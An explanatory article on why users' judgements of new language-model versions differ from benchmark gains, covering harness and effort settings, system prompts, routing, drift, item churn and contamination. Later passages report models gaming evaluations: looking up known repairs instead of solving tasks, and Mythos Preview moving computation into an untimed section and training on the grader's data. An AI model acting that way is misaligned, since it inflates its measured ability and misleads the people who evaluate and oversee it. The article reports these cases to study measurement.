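# Why users' impressions of a new AI model differ from its measured gains

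## What is being compared when people say a new model is better

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, replace them with newer versions every few months. Buyers, programmers and regulators want to know how much better the new version is. They can ask people who use it, look at test scores, or wait for studies of people using it at work. These methods often give different answers about how much the model has improved, and sometimes about whether it has improved at all.

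Claude Opus 4.7, which the American company Anthropic released on 16 April 2026, is a well-documented case. Anthropic presented it as a direct upgrade of Opus 4.6, then ten weeks old, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) described it in similar terms. The AI Corner's newsletter article *The AI Upgrade Trap* later reported that scores rose on twelve of fourteen benchmarks, including from 80.8% to 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. Yet in less than two days, a Reddit post calling the new model "a serious regression" collected 2,300 upvotes. Most of these figures are accurate, though several mean less than they seem to.

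### Checking the figures

People often compare models using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes SWE-bench Verified, in which a model receives problem reports from popular Python projects and must repair the code. A repair passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking others.

In the text of its announcement, Anthropic claimed only that Opus 4.7 shows better results than Opus 4.6 "across a range of benchmarks", and it put the scores in a chart. *Opus 4.7 is now available in Kiro*, Kaviani's post about a coding tool hosted by Amazon, describes what appears to be the same chart row by row. Scores rise in twelve of the fourteen rows, and the gain on SWE-bench Verified is exactly the amount in the newsletter. The score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder related benchmark, rises from 53.4% to 64.3%, a figure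 that also appears in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. The newsletter's count is therefore right, but its later remark that every benchmark improved is wrong and contradicts that count.

The tally is still a poor summary because a rise of 0.4 points on a multilingual question test counts the same as a rise of 13 points on reading scientific charts. Two benchmarks appear twice, once with tools and once without, so the fourteen rows cover twelve tests. One of the two falls was on CyberGym, which measures whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1 against 73.8 for Opus 4.6, but Anthropic had originally reported 66.6 for Opus 4.6 and raised the figure after adjusting the software it used to run the test. With the original figure, Opus 4.7 would have improved on thirteen of the fourteen rows. Anthropic had also experimented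 with reducing the model's cyber abilities during training, so the flat CyberGym score may be partly intended.

The choice of tests in the chart matters as much. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, the newsletter writer thezvi pointed to a test outside the chart, on retrieving details from very long texts, where the score fell from 91.9% for Opus 4.6 to 59.2% for Opus 4.7. That drop is more than twice the largest gain in the chart. According to thezvi, Opus 4.6 reached its score with a very large allowance for reasoning, used in a way that Opus 4.7 does not support.

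Independent scores also show a gain, but a smaller one. Epoch AI is a research group that runs its own tests. Its page *Claude Opus 4.7* lists a score of 83% on SWE-bench Verified, and its page *Claude Opus 4.6* lists 79% for the previous model. That gain of about four points compares with nearly seven in Anthropic's own figures, probably because the two organisations ran the test under different conditions. On Epoch's overall index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, Opus 4.7 scores 157 and Opus 4.6 scores 156.

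The newsletter also attributes the figure of a 13% improvement on 93 tasks to the chief executive of Cursor, a maker of programming software. In the announcement, Mario Rodriguez, the chief product officer of another company, reported that figure. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, reported a rise from 58% to 70% on Cursor's own benchmark.

DigitalToday's account of the backlash, which relays a Business Insider story of 17 April, gives the same 2,300 upvotes, along with 14,000 likes for a post on X saying that Opus 4.7 had not improved on 4.6. Users also shared specific failures, including a résumé that the model rewrote with a different school and surname. The startup founder Jeremy Howard, however, praised Opus 4.7 as the first model that "understands" what he does. The counts are real, but an upvote is only a sign that someone agreed with a post, not that they had tried both versions,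 and nobody counted the users who noticed no change. These numbers therefore don't support the newsletter's claim that thousands of developers spent two days describing the model as broken.

Some of the anger that seemed to be about Opus 4.7 was also about earlier versions. Two days before the release, Fortune (2026) reported that heavy users were complaining of ignored instructions and inappropriate shortcuts, so they could only have meant earlier versions. The newsletter lists a complaint from an AI director at the chipmaker AMD among the reactions to Opus 4.7. But Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* had already quoted a senior director at AMD, apparently the same person, saying that Claude had regressed, when Opus 4.7 was still only a rumour.

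### The model and what surrounds it

A model version is a trained network, a very large set of numbers that turns input text into output text and stays the same after training. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are two such sets, and a version change replaces one with the other. However, users only use a model inside a product, and several other parts of the product also changed on 16 April.

The largest of these parts is the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, lets the model open files, run commands and see the results. Testing a model that acts through such software means testing "the harness and the model working together", as Anthropic puts it. In the CyberGym correction, a change of harness settings moved the score of Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points with no change to the model. That is more than the whole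 published gain on SWE-bench Verified.

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. More reasoning usually gives better answers but takes longer and costs more. With Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a new level, "xhigh", and made it the default in Claude Code, while older models kept a default of "high". A programmer who accepted the defaults and moved from 4.6 to 4.7 therefore changed both the model and the effort level. Caitlin Colgrove of the data company Hex, an early tester quoted by Anthropic, judged that Opus 4.7 at low effort roughly equalled Opus 4.6 at medium effort. If that holds generally, the newer model can look better, equal or worse depending on the effort level set for each.

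Users may also be comparing different system prompts, the standing instructions that a product's maker places ahead of whatever the user types. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, found that Anthropic had updated the prompt of its chat product along with the model. In Claude Code, the company added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, later tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April. The instruction could make Opus 4.7 on 17 April seem worse than Opus 4.6 had seemed a week earlier, but because it affected both models, it cannot explain why one would do worse than the other in Claude Code on the same day. Programmers who reached the model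 through Anthropic's direct interface, without Claude Code, never had the instruction.

Users' own prompts also affect the comparison. Anthropic warned at launch that Opus 4.7 takes instructions literally, whereas earlier models interpreted them loosely or skipped parts, and it advised people to revise their prompts. A prompt that worked because the old model inferred what the user meant could now give a less detailed result, even though the new model follows it more exactly.

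The price also changed in a way that was only partly visible. Anthropic charges per token, the unit of text a model processes, and kept that rate the same. But the new version splits text differently, so the same input can use up to 35% more tokens. DigitalToday reported that some subscribers hit their usage limit after three questions. For them, "worse" may have meant getting less work out of the same subscription, which accuracy scores don't measure.

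### Three kinds of evidence

A practitioner impression is a regular user's judgement of a model, formed in ordinary work without controlled measurement. Its great advantage is that it comes from real work, and it also takes in qualities that few tests score. In *Why does Opus 5 feel worse to work with?*, a programmer who blogs as Mun logadan (2026) accepted that Opus 5, released in July 2026, was more capable than Opus 4.7. He still found it a downgrade, because the older models stopped to ask when his intentions were unclear. A typical benchmark task is self-contained and has no one to ask, so asking doesn't improve a model's score. Opus 4.7 had itself been called a regression in April, but by August it was one of the older models that he and the colleagues he had spoken with preferred. Each impression covers only one person's tasks, however, and thezvi noted that experiences of Opus 4.7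 varied more from person to person than with earlier models.

In a benchmark, both versions do the same tasks and are graded the same way. This makes the comparison cleaner but narrower, since the score covers only the tasks included. The customer results in Anthropic's announcement show how much the measured gain can depend on the choice of tasks. Bolt, which makes an app-building tool, found Opus 4.7 up to 10% better. The retailer Rakuten reported that it solved three times as many production tasks as its predecessor. At the security firm XBOW, the score on a test of reading what is on a screen rose from 54.5% to 98.5%. These results all describe the same version change, so there is no single amount by which Opus 4.7 is better. Anthropic also chose which customers to quote, and it was unlikely to include a company that saw no gain.

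Studies of real work measure how long people take to do their jobs, how much they finish or how good the work is. In the strongest design, a randomised trial, chance decides which people or tasks get the AI, so researchers can attribute a difference to it. The evaluation group METR ran a trial like this with experienced programmers in 2025. The announcement of Opus 4.7 contained no study of this kind. It did cite GDPval-AA, an evaluation built from office work in finance, law and other fields, but that evaluation tests a model on realistic tasks and doesn't measure whether it shortens anyone's working day. Studies of real work are also slow. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 six weeks after Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 eight weeks after that, and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* presents another successor. If a trial needs several months to recruit people and collect results, most of its readers will usually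 have stopped using the model it describes.

| Evidence | Who chooses the tasks | What it scores | What it compares with | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner impressions | The user, through whatever work comes up | Overall satisfaction, including tone, speed and the need for supervision | A memory of the old version, often on other tasks and at other settings | Changes on tasks the user never tries; users who notice nothing and post nothing |
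| Benchmark scores | The benchmark's makers; developers then pick which results to publish | Whether each answer passes a fixed check | The old version on the same tasks, ideally in the same harness | Users' own prompts, unstated wishes, and any work left over once the check passes |
| Studies of real work | Usually the participants' jobs, within limits the researchers set | Time, output or quality of finished work | Similar work without AI or, less often, with an older version | The newest versions; people and jobs outside the sample |

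### A gap in both directions

Users can miss a measured gain. Thousands of people endorsed the claim that Opus 4.7 was no improvement, but it scored higher than Opus 4.6 on every benchmark for which Epoch AI lists both. Similarly, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, many users asked for the previous model back. Users can also see a bigger gain than the benchmarks show. Many programmers greeted Claude Opus 4.5 as a leap in late 2025, although Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* puts it at 152 on the overall index, one point below the model Google had released six days earlier.

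The users were not necessarily wrong in either case. A combined index can stay almost flat while one ability changes a lot. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, Epoch's index rose by one point, while the share of chess puzzles solved rose from 21% to 41%. Someone whose work depends on the ability that improved will notice a large gain. But Opus 4.7 scored far lower at retrieving details from long documents, so someone who relies on that may have good reason to call the same release a regression.

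### Why developers need to know which evidence to believe

A person who misjudges an upgrade can usually switch back or try another product. Misjudging a model is more serious when a developer or government has set a capability threshold, a level of ability chosen in advance at which it requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic tests its models against such thresholds under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 lists the areas examined: chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and serious misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

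Much of the reasoning in these documents consists of comparing models. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond its most capable model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 states that the model is "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5. For Opus 4.7, the comparison was with Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model whose release Anthropic had limited because of its cyber abilities. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi argued that if Mythos did not trigger the policy, one can assume that a weaker model should not either. That argument depends on ranking the models correctly. Here the ranking looks solid, because Mythos leads in all eleven rows of the launch chart that have a figure for both models, though by less than two points in two of them. When models are closer in ability, their order could depend on which benchmarks the developer ran, in which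 harness and at what effort.

A developer that relies on scores that understate a model's ability may release a dangerous model without the safeguards it promised. It may also hold back a model that poses no new danger if users' enthusiasm overstates its ability. Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 on CyberGym with one harness and 73.8 with another, so if a company had set a threshold at 70, the choice of harness alone would have determined whether the model crossed it.

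The kinds of evidence available also differ by danger. Very few users try to make a biological weapon, so their impressions provide almost no evidence about that risk, and the developer has to rely mainly on tests. For the risk of automated AI research, one company can have all three kinds of evidence, because the developer's engineers form impressions of the model by using it every day, run the benchmarks, and can in principle measure their own work. These kinds of evidence can conflict.

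## Checking whether something other than the model changed

An investigation of a complaint, or of sudden praise, should start by checking whether the product changed in some way unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic has twice confirmed complaints that at first looked like ordinary variation. In both cases users had noticed a real problem, though many guessed the wrong cause, usually that the company had secretly weakened the model to save money.

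### Serving faults

Software handles each user's request by choosing a machine, running the trained network on it and turning the resulting probabilities into text. A fault in this software can make answers worse even when the network has not changed.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises Anthropic's account of three infrastructure faults in August and September 2025. A routing error involving the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips corrupted the output of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days and of Sonnet 4 for nine. A fault in a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a chip, disrupted the step that picks out the most likely next tokens and affected Haiku 3.5 for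 almost two weeks.

These faults were hard to recognise because they overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware. In its status notices, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic dated the start of one Sonnet 4 bug to 5 August, but it opened an incident only about a month later. It said that detailed user reports helped it find the bugs, and that it never lowers quality on purpose because of demand.

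The usual sign of a serving fault is inconsistency. The same prompt gets a good answer and then a poor one an hour later, or garbled text appears in an otherwise normal reply. To test for this, a user can send one prompt many times over several days, and also send it through a second route, such as a cloud company that hosts the same model. The user can also check the developer's status page, though for most of August 2025 it would have shown nothing about these bugs.

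### Effort settings, system prompts and the harness

In spring 2026, before Opus 4.7 came out, users were complaining about Claude Code. Axios reported a popular theory among them that Anthropic had "nerfed" Claude to control costs or free computing power for its Mythos model. In late April, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in its products, none of which altered the model.

In one case, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium on 4 March because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the screen seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent answers and much shorter waits. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog box and later added more notices, but most users stayed on the new default, and many reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic restored the old default on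 7 April and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

When effort has been lowered, answers become faster and cheaper from a particular day, and get worse mainly on difficult tasks. To test for this, a user can set the effort by hand and run the same tasks at each level. Effort settings aren't equivalent between versions, and the difference can be larger than the one level that an early tester saw between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, lower settings on Claude Fable 5 often beat "xhigh" on earlier models, and high settings can lead it to deliberate more than routine work needs.

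The second change was a bug. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's earlier reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so the model kept working with little record of why it had made its previous choices. Users described it as forgetful and repetitive. Someone who suspects a fault like this can repeat the task in a fresh session, where this bug would not have appeared. Anthropic's own staff missed it, partly because an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most of their sessions. After they started looking, they took more than a week to find the cause.

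The third change, the system prompt line about short answers, came with Opus 4.7. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss. The company found the 3% drop only later, when it used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the prompt to see what each one did. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that by July the company had cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. A single line added to a system prompt may therefore do more harm than removing most of the prompt. The July result also deserves some caution, since the company's earlier testing had missed the 3% drop.

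A changed system prompt tends to alter the model's response length, tone or habits in one product but not in others. A programmer can check for this by sending the same request through the product and through the API, the direct interface to the model, which doesn't use the product's system prompt. Anthropic says none of the three changes affected the API, so this comparison would have shown all of them.

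The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, uneven decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses and that some did not trust its eventual explanation. Anthropic's account supports the users' main claim that the tool had become worse, but not the theory that the company deliberately weakened it for the sake of Mythos. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that it didn't, though, and medium effort did use less computing power per answer.

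### Routing to another model

The model name that users see may not tell them which model answered. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router in ChatGPT chose among several variants, including a fast one, a smaller one and one that reasoned at length (Fortune, 2025). The router broke on launch day. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quotes the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that the fault lasted "a chunk of the day" and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

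Some first impressions of GPT-5 therefore came from people who had not used it as OpenAI intended. In his post, reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman also promised to change the rule the router uses to choose a model and to show more clearly which model is answering. Adjusting that rule can change the quality of answers even when the router is working. Repairing the router could not resolve other complaints that week, which were about losing the older GPT-4o.

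Anthropic deliberately switches some requests to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, to an older model. Fable 5 has the same trained network as Mythos 5, which only selected partners may use, but separate AI systems called classifiers screen its requests. If a classifier detects a topic such as cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests.

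That average is a poor guide to any one user's experience, because the switches are concentrated in a few subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports two scores that the testing firm Vals AI gave Fable 5 on a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 56% when each refusal counted as a failure. The choice of scoring method changed the firm's overall index by only about 0.2 points. A web developer and a virologist could therefore give opposite but accurate accounts of Fable 5.

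Some products show the switch more clearly than others. According to Anthropic's system card, its apps tell the user which model answered, while the API by default blocks the request and gives a reason. The Batch found that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model they had tested. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 also had a safeguard that would silently downgrade some requests about advanced AI development. After researchers objected, Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and told Fortune that it would make this safeguard visible.

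Routing can also explain praise for a model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company retrained its biology classifier in August 2026, cutting biology-related switches to another model by about 85% in its own tests. The remaining switches now went to Opus 5, a stronger model than Opus 4.8. A nurse who asked about laboratory results in July and again in August might have found Fable 5 much better because of the classifier update. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from The Batch, reports that Opus 5 similarly passes some cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, though less often than Fable 5 does.

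A sharp difference in quality between subjects, or between questions that seem equally hard, is a sign of routing. To check, users can look for a notice or log entry that names the model, choose the model by hand where the product allows it, and reword a question to avoid a sensitive subject. If rewording restores the quality of the answers, a classifier was probably responsible.

### Usage limits

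The Claude Code bug that discarded reasoning also stopped the system from reusing text it had already processed. Repeated requests normally take less computation because of this reuse, and Anthropic believes its loss is why some subscribers ran out of their allowance so quickly. The company reset all subscribers' limits on 23 April.

Access rules can have a similar effect. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge for it separately. As of September 2026, Anthropic also bills some API requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything. A subscriber who uses up their allowance and switches to a cheaper model may remember the whole week as a decline in quality. Recording which model did each task and how many tokens the task used distinguishes a smaller allowance from worse answers.

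### A new version under the old name

Sometimes a model changes while keeping the same name. Providers let programmers call a model by a general name and can later point that name at an updated version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

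The best-known study of this kind of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. One test asked whether a given number was prime. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become worse, which users had been saying for months.

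In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. A model gains its capabilities in a long, expensive first stage of training, while developers adjust its behaviour cheaply and often through later fine-tuning. All 500 numbers in the test were prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 numbers that were not prime, they found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime", without either really looking for divisors.

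Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-prime numbers of their own, and accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. Always guessing "prime" would score only 50% on the new set, so the decline appears real, though the March version could have reached its higher score by recognising easy non-primes and guessing the rest. Chen and colleagues drew their numbers at random, so many were even or ended in 5, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor left out any with a divisor below 30. The March version also followed an instruction to reason step by step, and scored only 60% without it. The June version ignored the instruction and gave replies that averaged four characters.

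The programming test shows more clearly how a change in behaviour can mislead. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as working code fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share that passed instead rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. In another test, on questions that need several facts, the score rose from 1% to 38%, partly because the March version had written answers in a form that the surrounding software could not read.

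Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that the distinction between changed behaviour and lost ability is little comfort to someone whose program has stopped working. It still helps that person decide what to try, because a new prompt or a few lines of code can often fix changed behaviour but can't restore a lost ability.

### Prompts written for the old model

The last possible cause to check is the user's own prompt. People who use a model for months accumulate instructions that correct its weaknesses, and a newer model may still follow them even though it no longer has those weaknesses. For example, Claude Code's old system prompt included an instruction to write no comments in code by default, because earlier models often wrote incorrect ones. Newer models can judge when a comment helps, so for them the rule mostly prevents good comments.

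An experiment with image generators gives an idea of how much prompts can matter. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture by describing it to a model. They randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden step that rewrote the prompt. Participants did not know which they had. Each made at least ten attempts, and the best-performing fifth of participants earned a bonus. The researchers generated ten images from every prompt and scored their similarity to the target, with 1 being a perfect match.

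People with DALL-E 3 came closer to the target, by 0.0164 on average. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To separate the two effects, the researchers ran the prompts written for each model on the other one as well:

| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | starting point | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020, too small to tell from chance | +0.0164 |

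Changing only the model (along the top row) gives 51% of the total gain, and then changing the prompts (down the right-hand column) gives the rest. Someone who switched to DALL-E 3 but kept using old prompts would have received about half of the improvement. The better prompts barely helped on DALL-E 2, so people could not have prepared for the upgrade by writing them earlier.

GPT-4's rewriting of users' prompts removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage. It often added details or changed the meaning, which is harmful when the goal is to copy a picture exactly. Users could not see the rewriting and would reasonably have blamed the image model.

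The even split probably doesn't carry over to other upgrades. The experiment tested one pair of image models in a single 25-minute session, and the whole gain was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Different people wrote the two sets of prompts, so Jahani and colleagues did not observe anyone giving up an old habit, which may take much longer.

For language models the evidence is weaker and comes mostly from developers. Anthropic warns that skills (saved instructions for particular kinds of task) written for earlier models are often "too prescriptive" for Fable 5 and can make its output worse, but it gives no figures. The large cut to Claude Code's system prompt did not measurably change scores, which shows that newer models no longer needed most of those instructions but not that the instructions were doing harm. A developer also has an interest in blaming disappointing results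 on its customers' prompts. Still, some of the warnings are specific enough to check. Opus 5 already checks its own work, so old instructions to verify everything make it check too much. On Fable 5, an old prompt that tells the model to write out its internal reasoning can trigger a classifier, which hands the request to the older Opus 4.8.

### A checklist

1. Pin the version. Call the model by the name of a fixed version, where the provider offers one, and record which model answered each request. Save the old version's answers too, because providers withdraw old versions.

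2. Fix the effort setting. Set it explicitly for both versions, and try more than one level.

3. Rerun saved tasks. Use real tasks from before the change, in fresh sessions, both in the product and through the API. Run each one several times, on different days, to see how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. In Chen and colleagues' opinion survey, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June, but it also disagreed with itself on 3% to 7% of questions when they asked the same version twice.

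4. Rewrite the prompts. Start with a short prompt that states the goal, and add back only the old instructions that improve the result. Then run the old and new prompts on both versions, as in the DALL-E experiment, so that the new model doesn't get credit for better instructions that would have helped the old one as well.

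## Reading a change in benchmark scores

After ruling out a fault in the product, someone can compare the two models' benchmark scores. The difference shows how many more tasks the new model passed, but not whether it failed any that the old one passed.

### Points and failures

Opus 4.7 scored 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 80.8% for Opus 4.6. This modest-looking gain of 6.8 points cut the share of failed tasks by about a third, from 19.2% to 12.4%. A programmer who has to find and correct the failures would face them in about one task in eight instead of one in five. The difference is larger for a job that needs several fixes in a row. If it needs five, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that all five work rises from 34% to 52%.

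A score change measured in points is most misleading near the top of the scale, where few points are left to gain. The table also includes a result on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Benchmark | Versions compared | Scores | Points gained | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | 53.4% to 64.3% | 10.9 | 23% |
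| SWE-bench Verified | Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | 80.8% to 87.6% | 6.8 | 35% |
| GPQA Diamond | Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | 91.3% to 94.5% | 3.2 | 37% |

Each row down the table shows a smaller gain in points but a larger share of failures removed. Failure rates are less reliable near a perfect score, though, because they depend on very few questions. The 37% cut in failures on GPQA Diamond comes from about six questions.

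Scores also vary from run to run. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview five times on SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of programming tasks that include screenshots, and the results ranged from 56.4% to 61.4%. If a developer ran two versions once each on that test, a gap of three or four points would be very little evidence that one was better.

### What an average hides

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a gain of 6.8 points means 34 more passes. Opus 4.7 could have passed 34 tasks that the old version failed and lost none, or passed 84 such tasks and failed 50 that the old version passed. The score would be the same, but in the second case some users would find that the new version fails at work the old one did well.

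Item churn is the share of questions on which a new version does reliably better or reliably worse than the old one. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) measured it from Llama 3 to 3.1 and from Qwen 2.5 to 3. These are small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a trained network). Each model answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times, on physics, law, psychology and economics.

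To separate real change from luck, Cacioli used the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient's improvement is larger than the test's measurement error. For each question, he subtracted the old version's share of correct answers from the new version's and divided the difference by the measurement error, estimated from how consistent the repeated answers were. A change counts as reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which in practice meant that a question had to gain or lose at least two correct answers out of ten.

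Most questions did not reliably change. Churn, the share that did, was 21% for Llama and 28% for Qwen. Qwen 3 did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254, so the 2.8-point gain in its average came from a surplus of only 52 questions. Half of the changed Qwen questions moved by at least nine answers out of ten, which is far too much to be noise. The Llama figure is less certain, because a second count in the same paper implies churn of about 30%.

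Some of this movement is predictable, since scores can't fall on questions the old version always got wrong or rise on those it always got right. But that can't explain why the losses clustered by subject. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics but improved in the other three subjects, and Qwen 3 got worse only at law. A physics student who upgraded to Llama 3.1 for its higher average would have ended up with a model that was worse at physics.

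Developers often test a model by running each question once, with the randomness turned off. This method catches much of this churn but misjudges whether many individual questions changed. For the Llama pair, single runs missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes they flagged were not reliable. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question would be enough for good reliability.

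Cacioli leaves open whether the most capable models available behave the same way. He could learn nothing from over half of the questions, because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong, and all the models ran in compressed form. The GPT-4 results in the previous section show that a much larger model can also lose some tasks while gaining others. But they don't justify applying the 21% or 28% figure to an upgrade such as Opus 4.7.

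### How a score can overstate a gain

A flaw in a benchmark distorts a comparison between two versions of a model only if it affects them unequally. If both had memorised the same twenty answers, both scores would be too high, but the gap between them would be about right. However, several common flaws tend to favour the newer version.

A benchmark score can rise because of contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench tasks come from public code, so contamination is hard to prevent. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 spent up to 15 turns per task trying to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reveal what they had memorized. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. OpenAI concluded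 that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training, and stopped reporting scores on it.

In the same audit, OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that an older model often failed. They found 59.4% of these faulty, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Many of the faulty tasks have tests that require something the task description doesn't mention, such as a particular function name. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%. Opus 4.7 scored 87.6%, so it must have passed at least 20 of them, and Mythos Preview, at 93.9%, must have passed more than 50. The models could have passed some of these by correctly guessing what programmers usually do, and others from memory. GPT-5.2's reasoning on one such task included the fact that a later release of the software had added the option the hidden test required.

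Contamination does not always explain a gain, however. Anthropic used an AI auditor to flag SWE-bench answers that looked memorised, then rescored its models without those tasks. At the auditor's standard setting, this reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The full lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13.1 points. For CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, Anthropic found most of the questions and answers in its training data. It rewrote 100 questions so that the answers changed, and Mythos Preview scored higher on the new ones than on the originals. Anthropic could not estimate the effect of contamination on a third benchmark, MMMU-Pro, and left the score out. These are the right kind of checks, although Anthropic ran them on its own model.

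A model can also look up the answer during the test. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro by Cursor. In 63% of its successful attempts, Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known repair from the web or the project's history instead of working it out. According to gmagazine's account of the study, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor closed off both routes, and newer models looked up answers more often than older ones. Part of the apparent progress between versions was therefore an improvement in searching. Cursor sells a competing model, but it reported a larger drop for that model, 20.7 points. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) reports that one leading model's score fell by 21.48 points on a corrected version of the benchmark built by researchers in Shanghai. Searching is useful at work, but a model can't look up the repair for a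 bug that nobody has fixed yet.

Some models exploit the grading. In Anthropic's tests of AI research skills, Mythos Preview had to make a training program run faster, and in one attempt it moved the computation into a part of the program that wasn't timed. In another task, it had to build a forecasting model, and it found the data the grader would use and trained on them. Anthropic had not seen either trick in these tests before, and it excluded the affected runs. A tester who did not read the records would have reported the resulting scores as gains in ability. Even without tricks, a model can write code that passes the tests but that the software's maintainers would reject.

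A developer can train a model on exercises that resemble a benchmark's questions, which is harder to detect than training on the questions themselves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) predicted each model's score on a benchmark from its results across many others. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. The paper treats this as weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things. A programmer may be happy with a model that specialises in code, but someone who reads its coding score as a sign of general ability would overestimate the model.

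The last source of exaggeration is unequal test conditions, as the first section showed with CyberGym. Mythos Preview's lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, varies with the conditions in Anthropic's figures. The lead is 7 points against OpenAI's published score, which came from a specialised harness. It is 14 points against the 68.3% that Anthropic gives for GPT-5.4 under the standard limits, and 17 points when both models get more time and a corrected set of tasks.

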